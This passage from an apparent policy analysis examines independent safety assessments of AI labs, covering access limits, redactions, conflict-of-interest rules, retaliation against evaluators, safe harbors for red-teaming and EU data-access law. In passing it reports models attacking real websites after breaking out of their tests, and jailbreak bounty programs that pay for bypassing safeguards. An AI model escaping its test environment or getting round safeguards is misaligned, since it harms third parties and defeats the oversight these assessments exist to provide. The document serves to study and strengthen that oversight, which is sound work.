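| Internal-only models | No published results | No announced ban |
| What employees say | No announced rule | Needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof |
| What the assessor may disclose | Access requests, refusals, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations affected its conclusions |

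Apollo's protection for unfavorable findings is valuable, but the word "simply" limits it, because almost any embarrassing fact about a lab's internal systems is also confidential. If Apollo found that a monitor had failed for a month, OpenAI could object to the technical details without mentioning the embarrassment. The rule would be stronger if the company had to explain what harm each redaction prevented and someone else judged whether the explanation was good enough.

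The attestation rule applies when an employee tells Apollo something useful. Suppose an engineer says a test has been broken since October. Apollo can look for the fault in records it is allowed to see, and if it finds the fault, it can publish. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the statement formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

There is a fair argument for this rule, since one employee can be mistaken and a published remark might identify the person who made it. But the rule also requires a company to confirm evidence against itself, which could skew what readers see. Suppose Apollo heard ten reassuring remarks and ten worrying ones that it couldn't verify, and OpenAI confirmed nine of the reassuring remarks and five of the worrying ones. Then 64 percent of the remarks readers saw would be reassuring, compared with 50 percent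 of those Apollo heard. This could happen just because OpenAI's lawyers were more cautious about bad news, without anyone lying.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This format may reduce the damage from redactions, because a reader can see the claim and the verdict even if some of the evidence for the verdict is missing. The developer also learns which of its claims it can still rely on.

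### What meta-transparency can't repair

Both agreements give the assessor the right to tell the public what limits it worked under, which is called meta-transparency. Apollo Research treats this right as an essential condition of its pilot. The right gives a lab a reason to grant the assessor's requests, because the assessor may report any refusal. Knowing the limits also helps readers judge how much to trust a reassuring result.

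A short calculation shows the effect. Let *p* be the chance, before the assessment, that a model has a serious fault, and let *d* be the chance that the assessment would find it. If the assessors never raise a false alarm and they find nothing, the remaining chance of a fault is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If *p* is 0.5 and the assessors had excellent access, with *d* at 0.8, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to about 17 percent. If their access was poor and *d* was only 0.2, the chance is still 44 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the poor access might believe the first number. Meta-transparency corrects that mistake, but only better access can lower the chance from 44 percent to 17.

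Apollo may already be in this position. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also warned that it might not reach a definitive finding. Because Apollo was free to discuss the limits, outsiders learned of them with most of the four months left, when OpenAI could still relax them. If OpenAI doesn't, the main question will remain unanswered even though Apollo disclosed the limits.

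Meta-transparency is also difficult in practice because an assessor can't always describe missing evidence without revealing it, and can't report that a document was withheld if it never knew the document existed. Meta-transparency therefore works best when the assessor can name what it was refused, such as a particular set of transcripts.

### The AEF-1 standard

If every assessor negotiates its own disclosures, readers will have trouble comparing them. The AI Evaluator Forum tried to solve this with AEF-1, a 19-page set of minimum conditions with a checklist that evaluators can publish alongside their results. METR used it for the four-company report, and Transluce will use it at OpenAI. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, explains how it applies each of the main parts:

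| Part of AEF-1 | How SecureBio applies it |
|---|---|
| Access and resources | It asks for models close to the version the lab will release, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It discloses what it received and states whether that was enough. |
| Conflicts of interest | It accepts no money that depends on the results and no control by a developer. It discloses its funding and other relevant interests. |
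| Analytic autonomy | It chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. The lab sees the report early and can point out confidential business information. |
| Methods and results | It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, what the results were, and how long it had the model. |
| Sensitive information | It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. A lab can't use redactions to hide poor performance, and SecureBio states whether any redaction affects its conclusions. |

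The first part shows the standard's main weakness, that it governs evaluators and not labs. An evaluator with poor access can still comply by admitting that its access was poor. The part on methods is probably the most useful to other researchers, because it gives them what they need to judge or repeat a test. SecureBio adds its own rules. For instance, it keeps a secret set of test questions and checks whether models do suspiciously better on questions that labs might have seen. It also publishes its own report alongside the lab's, so that the lab can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context.

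The part on conflicts of interest has drawn the most criticism. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares its clauses with the rules in other fields. Section 2.4 covers only evaluation staff who simultaneously work for the company or a direct competitor, which leaves out people who quit last month, finished a consulting job or are waiting for a job offer. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

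Bak-Coleman points to METR's assessment of Anthropic in the fall of 2026. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No", which was literally correct. METR disclosed the talks elsewhere in its report, which suggests that its practice went further than the question required, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer without disclosing them.

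Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator organizationally or financially, but it doesn't mention control by a competitor. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify the firm. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The standard also barely covers relatives and friends. In Bak-Coleman's invented example, an evaluator gives his shares in a lab to his sister, who offers him a job there during his evaluation. None of the checklist's specific questions would catch this. He also objects that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

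These are real gaps, and most of them could be closed with a sentence or two. But Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", and his examples don't establish that, because none shows a finding that changed. Banning everyone with past ties to a lab would be a mistake. Charnock and colleagues point out that few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked at one of the companies. Wider disclosure, with recusal for anyone negotiating a job, would deal with the worst cases and still leave enough people to do the work.

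The AI Evaluator Forum asked more of the labs themselves in an open letter on September 18, 2026. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed, calls for public release of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Labs could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's terms with Transluce are broader and cover any non-public information. The letter also asks labs to let evaluators report disagreements with one another and with the company's staff.

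### Quarterly reports and narrow redactions

Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of disclosure: the assessment stays entirely secret, the public learns only that it took place, the evaluator publishes a summary of its findings, or the evaluator publishes a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. Readers cannot judge anything from the first two, and the second may also mislead them, because people can mistake the fact that an assessment took place for a good result.

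They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. A fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether redactions affected its conclusions. The lab would have a limited time to correct errors and a narrow right to remove sensitive information. It would then publish its own response, with a plan for the recommendations it accepts and an explanation for any important ones it rejects.

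The paper also discusses an exit clause, under which a lab could block publication of the findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. This might persuade a hesitant lab to take part, but readers would have to guess whether a blocked report contained serious findings or a routine dispute over trade secrets. The lab would also be most likely to use the clause when the findings mattered most. Charnock and colleagues conclude that labs should guarantee they can't block publication.

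Existing practice falls between these options. The companies let METR publish the four-company report without their approval, but the published version omitted some supporting context, and METR could not mark each omission. Quarterly reporting would be more expensive than a single report because lawyers and engineers would have to check a large body of evidence four times a year.

The definition of a "narrow" redaction matters more than the schedule. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that a lab could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavorable. METR's work at Anthropic two months later showed that a large redaction can fit within those limits.

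### METR on the pace of research at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If models help build better models, progress could become too fast for governments or the company to manage. The answer also affects Anthropic's safety rules, which treat automated research as a risk.

About two and a half full-time-equivalent METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, computing for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is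 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

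The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

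Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the omissions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

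The company's objection is understandable, because a precise account of how Anthropic doubled its pace would help competitors do the same, which is also bad for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. That made the evidence commercially sensitive, and it probably counted as intellectual property too, so neither Amodei's limits nor those in the Forum's letter would have changed much. The most important evidence on this subject will nearly always qualify for redaction.

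A second group of reviewers would help more than a tighter definition. At the Health Effects Institute, a separate committee reviews each study and publishes its critique. An AI intermediary could similarly ask a few people who had no part in the assessment to read the unredacted version under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions. The public would then have two independent judgments of the evidence, and Anthropic's competitors would learn little more than they do now.

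Readers got a more precise estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research only because METR had access to private documents. Anthropic's public risk report in August had stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

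METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accompanied the main report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic allowed both criticisms to be published, which counts in favor of the arrangement.

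The Associated Press covered the report the same day, in a story Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the report had moved many people toward expecting powerful AI sooner. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Lorica thought the report sharpened a question for regulators, who would have to define AI-driven self-improvement before restricting it. These readers relied on METR's reputation for much of the argument, and a less trusted evaluator with the same redactions would have persuaded fewer of them.

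### The 2020 Facebook election studies

Researchers need more than the freedom to publish if the company controls how the evidence is produced. Academics in Facebook's studies of the 2020 US election had stronger publication rights than any of the 2026 AI agreements provide, but the results still led to a dispute over something the company had done to its own product.

Facebook (now Meta) announced the project in August 2020. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both worked with Social Science One, led the academic side. They chose 15 more academics, who designed the studies with researchers at the company.

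Facebook covered the research costs, but the academics took no pay from it. The lead academic authors had the final word on each paper's text and on decisions about the analysis. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance so that neither side could change them unnoticed after seeing the results. Facebook could object on legal or privacy grounds, but it could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. In return, it kept the raw data, and its own employees ran the experiments and processed individual users' records.

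The first four papers came out in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023, about two years later than the company originally expected. Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to rank posts by what it predicts will interest the user. In one experiment, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues instead gave consenting users a chronological feed for three months around the election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

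Other papers found that removing reshared posts, or showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources, also had no detectable effect on polarization. A fourth found that conservatives and liberals on Facebook saw very different political news, and that most of the news that fact-checkers rated false circulated among conservatives.

Both sides could use the results. The academics got experiments larger than any university could have run alone, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the papers as further evidence that the platforms' main features did not by themselves cause harmful polarization. *Science* put the papers on its cover under the words "Wired to Split", and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta and its academic partners disagreed about what the research had shown. A three-month experiment in which everyone else keeps the old feed can't rule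 out effects that build up over years or across a whole society.

### "Independence by permission"

The project also had its own observer, Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed the collaboration from the inside and published his assessment in *Science* with the first papers. He judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but did not think future collaborations should copy the arrangement. He wrote that the research was independent, but that it was "independence by permission" from Meta.

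Wagner's concern was that Meta influenced the research before anyone wrote a paper, without needing to interfere with a finding. The academics did not understand the company's data, so they depended on Meta's staff, who did, to explain what it was possible to study. Social Science One's commission had been meant to solve this problem. Meta also influenced the pace and order of the work.

His phrase fits the AI pilots at least as well. Transluce and Apollo control their own text, but OpenAI decides which models, records and people they can see. Unlike the pilots, the election project had an outsider whose job was to watch the collaboration itself and who could publish what he saw. Under meta-transparency, the assessors would do this themselves.

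### The algorithm that changed during the experiment

In September 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, published a critique in *Science* of the chronological-feed study. They pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm after the election, while the experiment was still running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimated that the changes reduced the share of misinformation in users' ordinary feeds by about a quarter.

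Those ordinary feeds were the comparison group. If the ordinary and chronological feeds normally contained the same amount of misinformation, and emergency measures cut it by a quarter in the ordinary feed, the chronological feed would appear to contain a third more (1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.33). The measures covered only about half of the experiment, so the average distortion would be about 14 percent (1 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 1.14). A reader could conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation, when some of the protection came from a temporary version that Facebook later withdrew.

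Guess and colleagues stood by their study, replying that it had measured what they intended, the difference between a chronological feed and the algorithm as it worked in those months. They had also cautioned in the original article that the results might have been different at another time or with another algorithm.

The critique has a point, though it does not show that the experiment was badly run or overturn the finding that people's attitudes stayed much the same. A general warning that algorithms change is much less useful than a statement that this one changed during the study, in a direction that affected one of the main comparisons. Omitting that statement left readers, including those who cited the study in arguments over regulation, without a fact they needed to interpret it. The omission did not protect a secret, because the press had reported some of the emergency measures in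 2020.

This happened even though Meta could not veto the paper, because Meta controlled both the product under study and the record of changes to it. An AI lab has the same control over a live model, so readers need notice of changes as much as researchers do. An intermediary could publish the date and type of each change with the results, while the lab kept the technical details confidential. For example, a reader who knew that the safety filters had changed in the fourth week could ask whether the findings from the first three weeks still held.

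## Disagreements, retaliation and withdrawal

Guess and his critics argued in *Science*, where neither side could end the argument by shutting the other out. A lab can shut out assessors who work inside it, because it owns the building and the laptops they use. If OpenAI refuses to give Transluce the transcripts it needs to confirm a finding, Transluce must get someone to overrule the refusal, accept it, or leave.

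### Complaints inside the company

Under the terms it has published, Transluce first takes disputes over access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee and, if that isn't enough, approach the committee directly. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March seems to have had no formal route for disputes. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but as Charnock and colleagues point out, METR's public report describes no step METR could have taken if the company had refused.

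The company contact is an employee who can replace a broken login or find a missing file, which probably resolves most problems. But a contact usually can't overrule the team whose work the assessor is criticizing. Charnock and colleagues therefore want each lab to make a senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, formally accountable for the lab's response. A bad finding then reaches someone outside the team that caused it, but that person still works for the company and may want to play the finding down or lack the authority to order an expensive fix.

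A board-level body can overrule managers. Transluce calls OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee independent, which is partly true. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured the committee's power to halt a model's release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sat on the OpenAI Foundation's board but not on the company's. But the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company, and most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards. Such a committee is somewhat independent of management but much less independent of the company's financial success.

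The committee's right to the full report helps most in a dispute over redactions, because its members can see what management removed. It helps less in a dispute over access, since even the full report can't include evidence that Transluce never saw.

Delay can also defeat a complaint, and Transluce's published terms set no deadlines for answers. If the contact takes three working days to refuse a request, the executives take five, and the committee takes ten, the dispute uses up 18 of the roughly 30 working days in a six-week pilot. Transluce could then win the argument but have too little time left to use the transcripts. A contract could fix this by extending the assessment by the number of days spent waiting.

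Charnock and colleagues do not specify which concerns are serious enough to go to the board. They also note that assessors may not learn until their next visit that the company ignored a finding. An intermediary could set one threshold for escalating concerns that applies to all its assessors, and check whether the company has acted on their findings after they leave.

### Government and the public

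Charnock and colleagues suggest that, in exceptional cases, the evaluator send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would name that body and limit such reports to matters like possible crimes or imminent dangers. Officials don't work for the lab, and they may have the power to investigate it or order changes. But labs may refuse to host evaluators who can report them, so Charnock and colleagues consider this step hard to establish while assessments are voluntary. Governments also have interests of their own, as shown by the American request to keep unreleased models from the British institute.

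Politicians can get involved without any such clause. On September 9, 2026, two weeks after METR and Redwood published their report on the Hugging Face incident, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter telling OpenAI that the company might have limited the independent audit. The letter relied on press reports and published research, so publicity came before official attention. A single senator can demand answers but can't force a company to reopen an investigation.

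An assessor can make a public statement without any official's approval, but its contract must allow it, and the statement will only have an effect if people pay attention. Apollo made such a statement when it disclosed that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. An assessor that complains in public also risks annoying the people who will decide its next request. An intermediary could reduce that risk by publishing a monthly list of every request, the lab's decision and the number of days it took. Refusals and delays would then become public routinely, and no assessor would have to confront the lab to disclose them.

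An individual evaluator may disagree with their employer as well as the lab. An evaluation organization that hopes for more access might prefer to keep a serious concern quiet. Charnock and colleagues therefore want contracts to let individuals report serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from either the employer or the lab, in addition to any protection under whistleblower laws.

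### Testing without a contract

Most outside researchers have no contract and nobody to take a dispute to. The lecturer and the doctoral student could try part of their study on a public model, using prompts designed to elicit a hidden ability. If the prompts bypass the model's safeguards without permission, they break Anthropic's usage policy, and the company could close the pair's account before they finish.

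Companies have banned people for unwelcome findings. After the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films, the company banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency said publicly that the settlement didn't require Facebook to disable the accounts.

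Lawsuits are a greater threat because even a weak case is expensive to fight. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that the group had broken the platform's terms by collecting data and cost the company tens of millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case almost eight months later, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. A small research team might have withdrawn its report well before the ruling.

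Critics can also face legal demands in lawsuits they aren't part of. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring, including the advocacy group Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups. Although the subpoenas concerned advocacy rather than model testing, an evaluator that keeps confidential notes has reason to worry about similar demands. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts specify how evaluators will respond to such demands, for instance by notifying the lab and asking the court to keep the material confidential.

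### The safe-harbor proposal of 2024

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for independent testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for doing the research.

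The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher's attempt to bypass a safeguard can look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies could give reasons for each suspension and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. More than 100 people supported the idea in an open letter.

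Legal protection for researchers has a precedent in computer security. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organizations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorized and promise not to take legal action over it.

Labs have since adopted narrower versions. In August 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to attack an unreleased safety system and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a similar attack on its biological safeguards, open to vetted testers who signed confidentiality agreements. Both programs allowed attacks that the companies normally forbid. But each company chose the target and the participants, so the programs did not protect researchers who wanted to study other questions.

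Contracts for embedded assessors could include a safe harbor, and Charnock and colleagues were still recommending one in September 2026. Transluce's published terms don't mention one. A safe harbor that covered everything done in the name of research would also cover theft. Charnock and colleagues would protect only work that follows agreed methods and stays within the agreed scope, which gives evaluators another reason to keep to the rules.

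A lab's promise doesn't bind third parties, such as the owners of the real websites that models attacked after breaking out of their tests in the summer of 2026. An evaluator whose test led to an attack like that would need insurance or a lab's agreement to cover the damages, and an intermediary could buy one policy for many small teams.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A safe harbor for outsiders doesn't protect the employees who talk to them. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. The newspaper's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

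Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which became one of OpenAI's assessors six weeks later. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information and violating its policies. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specific reasons and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). On October 9 the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*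 (2026). It added in a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that each researcher had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator.

The researchers gave their side in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also denied leaking information to *The Information*, which had reported that a new OpenAI technique might make models harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

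- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
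- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

The reason Wang says she was given is unrelated to METR, but she doesn't accept it as the real one. She wrote that OpenAI's reasons were "simply not adding up" and warned that employees who work closely with outside safety groups could be next. NPR reported that all three called the reasons pretexts and alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

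Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without harming the three or revealing more secrets, and people who lose their jobs have a reason to tell the story in their own favor. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing the rules during the investigation. OpenAI could make this part of the dispute easy to check by publishing its policy on outside investigators as it stood in July, which would reveal nothing about any employee.

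The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and in November the company signed an agreement with METR. Their worst fear, that the work with METR would end, didn't come true. The second partly did, because the November program gave assessors much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. There is no public evidence that the dismissals caused this, and OpenAI may already have been planning a narrow pilot.

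### What employees can tell an assessor

An employee who knows about a broken test now has to consider what happened to METR's main contact. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, its staff don't know what those grounds were. Staff who are unsure what they could be dismissed for will tell an assessor less than the company's own rules allow.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside organizations. The approved list in Apollo's pilot partly does this, since employees on it have permission to talk. Employees who aren't on it are worse off because OpenAI will find out if they contact Apollo, so the route is useless for complaints about management.

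An access contract could protect employees in three ways. The lab would publish what staff may discuss with assessors, and would not punish anyone for honest disclosures within those limits. Before disciplining an employee who had worked with an assessor, it would give written reasons to a reviewer outside management. It would also tell the intermediary when it removed an assessor's contact, because losing the best-informed contact may make an assessment less reliable.

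With a shared log of the documents that employees give to assessors, an employee could prove they had permission, and the lab could check what was shared if a secret appeared in the press. Such protection would be hardest to apply in cases like Wang's. If the executive's email was the real reason for her dismissal, the matter had nothing to do with an assessor, and the lab should be free to apply its ordinary rules. If the email was a pretext, the protection should apply, so someone independent has to establish which it was.

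### When a lab would end access

Either side can end an assessment that the other wants to continue. A threat to do so is believable only if the side making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down.

Suppose an assessor is about to publish a damaging finding. Let *B* be the value of the rest of the assessment to the lab, *H* the harm it expects from the finding, and *S* the damage to its reputation from shutting the assessor out. Let *g* be the chance that the assessor can publish the finding anyway. The lab gains by ending access if

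(1 − g)H > B + S

With invented values of *B* = 6, *H* = 8 and *S* = 1, and no chance of publication after a break, the lab ends access because *H* is greater than *B* + *S*, which is 7. If the assessor has the right to announce why the work stopped, *S* might rise to 3. The lab would then continue access, because *B* + *S* would be 9.

A notice period changes the other side of the inequality by reducing the expected harm that the lab can prevent by ending access. If the lab must give 60 days' notice, the assessor may have time to finish. If the chance of publication is then 50 percent, ending access prevents only 4 units of expected harm, and the lab has no reason to do it even if *S* is still 1. But if the finding is bad enough that H = 20, the lab gains by ending access despite both protections, because it prevents 10 units of expected harm and the other side of the inequality is only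 9. These measures therefore protect ordinary bad findings better than the worst ones, for which the assessor may need a government to intervene.

A lab needs to be able to act at once if it suspects theft, but any security exception could become an excuse to cut off access. The contract could let the lab suspend access immediately but require an outside reviewer to rule on the suspension within five working days. If the reviewer rejected the lab's reason, the assessor would get the lost time back.

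Notice alone may not stop a company from withdrawing access. In March 2024 Meta announced that in August it would close CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Researchers asked Meta to keep the tool running through that year's elections, and the European Commission opened an investigation that covered the closure. Meta still closed the tool on schedule. The notice gave researchers five months to save data and look for alternatives, but Meta kept the power to decide.

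A lab can also withdraw cooperation without ending its contract with an evaluator. It can answer requests slowly, offer only older models or withhold its next model, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. A contract that only forbids early termination would not prevent any of this, so it also needs to list what the lab must provide and by when.

### When an evaluator would leave

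An evaluator deciding whether to withdraw weighs the work it can still do against the damage to its reputation from endorsing an assessment too limited to answer the question. As access shrinks, the evaluator can do less and its reputation is at greater risk, so its threat to leave becomes more believable. A lab that understands this can cut access gradually and stop just before the evaluator would leave. The evaluator can guard against this by announcing at the start which kinds of access it can't work without.

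Financial ties also affect whether an evaluator can credibly threaten to withdraw. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, so it would lose future access but no income by leaving. Accenture plans to invest heavily in its work with Anthropic, which makes a threat to leave much less credible. An evaluator with access to several labs is in a stronger position than one that depends on a single lab, because it can leave one and still have work.

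How much an evaluator's departure hurts a company depends on whether the company needs the evaluator. In 2020 the digital rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had helped to found, and said publicly that it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes. The partnership continued without it. The foundations' withdrawal from Social Science One also did Facebook little harm.

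Auditors have far more power. In October 2024 Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, and wrote that it could no longer rely on what management told it. The company's shares fell by about a third in a day. A listed company must have an auditor, and American rules require it to report a resignation within four business days, describe any disagreements and ask the auditor to state in a letter whether the description is accurate. An AI access contract could require a similar exchange of letters, but it could not recreate the legal requirement to have an auditor. Such a resignation can also hurt a company that may have done nothing wrong. A special committee of Super Micro's board later reported finding no misconduct.

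| Measure | Effect on a lab's threat to end access | Effect on an evaluator's threat to leave | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Weaker, because the evaluator may finish its report first | Gives the lab time to offer better terms, or to find a replacement | Meta gave five months' notice for CrowdTangle; Transluce's published terms include none |
| Multi-year term | Weaker, because leaving early breaks the contract | Also weaker, unless the evaluator may leave over poor access | METR's access at Anthropic has no end date, which is not a guaranteed term; the OpenAI pilots with Apollo and Transluce last months or weeks |
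| Several labs | Weaker if the others stay, since the one that leaves stands out | Stronger, because the evaluator keeps its other work | METR's report on four companies, all of them volunteers |
| Published reasons for refusal | Weaker if the reasons are poor | Stronger, because the public can judge the complaint | Transluce will report refused requests; American companies must disclose disagreements with departing auditors |

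The measures work better together. Having several labs take part could make an intermediary harder to abandon, but if one left and lost nothing, the others might follow. A shared contract could reduce that risk by ending the labs' terms in different years, so that they could not all leave at once, and by requiring a lab that leaves to pay its share of the budget for another year.

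## What law and government institutes add

A lab can refuse to sign an intermediary's contract, or leave when the contract expires. A law can take away that choice. The European Union has done this for the largest online platforms, and researchers can now ask a regulator to make those platforms share data.

### How a request reaches a platform

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two routes to platform data. Researchers who want data already visible on a platform's public pages apply to the company, and nonprofits qualify. Researchers who want internal data must belong to a research organization and apply through a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority that supervises online services in each member state. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the coordinators as intermediaries between researchers and companies.

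Suppose a Dutch university team wants internal records from TikTok, which has its EU base in Ireland. Under the article, whose text Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces, and the Commission's detailed rules, the request goes through five steps:

1. The team applies online to the Dutch or the Irish coordinator. The Dutch one can give an initial assessment, but the Irish one decides.
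2. The Irish coordinator checks seven conditions: affiliation, independence from commercial interests, disclosed funding, data security, a need for the data requested, a purpose connected with "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or public health, and a promise to publish the results free of charge. Within 80 working days it should either send TikTok a "reasoned request" or tell the team why not, though it can take longer if it explains the delay.
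3. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds: that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. The coordinator rules on the objection within 15 days. TikTok can ask for mediation, but the outcome does not bind the coordinator.
5. TikTok provides the data in the form the coordinator chose, such as a download or a secure environment.

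The second ground for objection could be very wide, because a company can call almost any internal record confidential. The Commission says commercial interests may justify stricter conditions of access but not an automatic refusal. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to nothing may have to go through the Irish appeals process.

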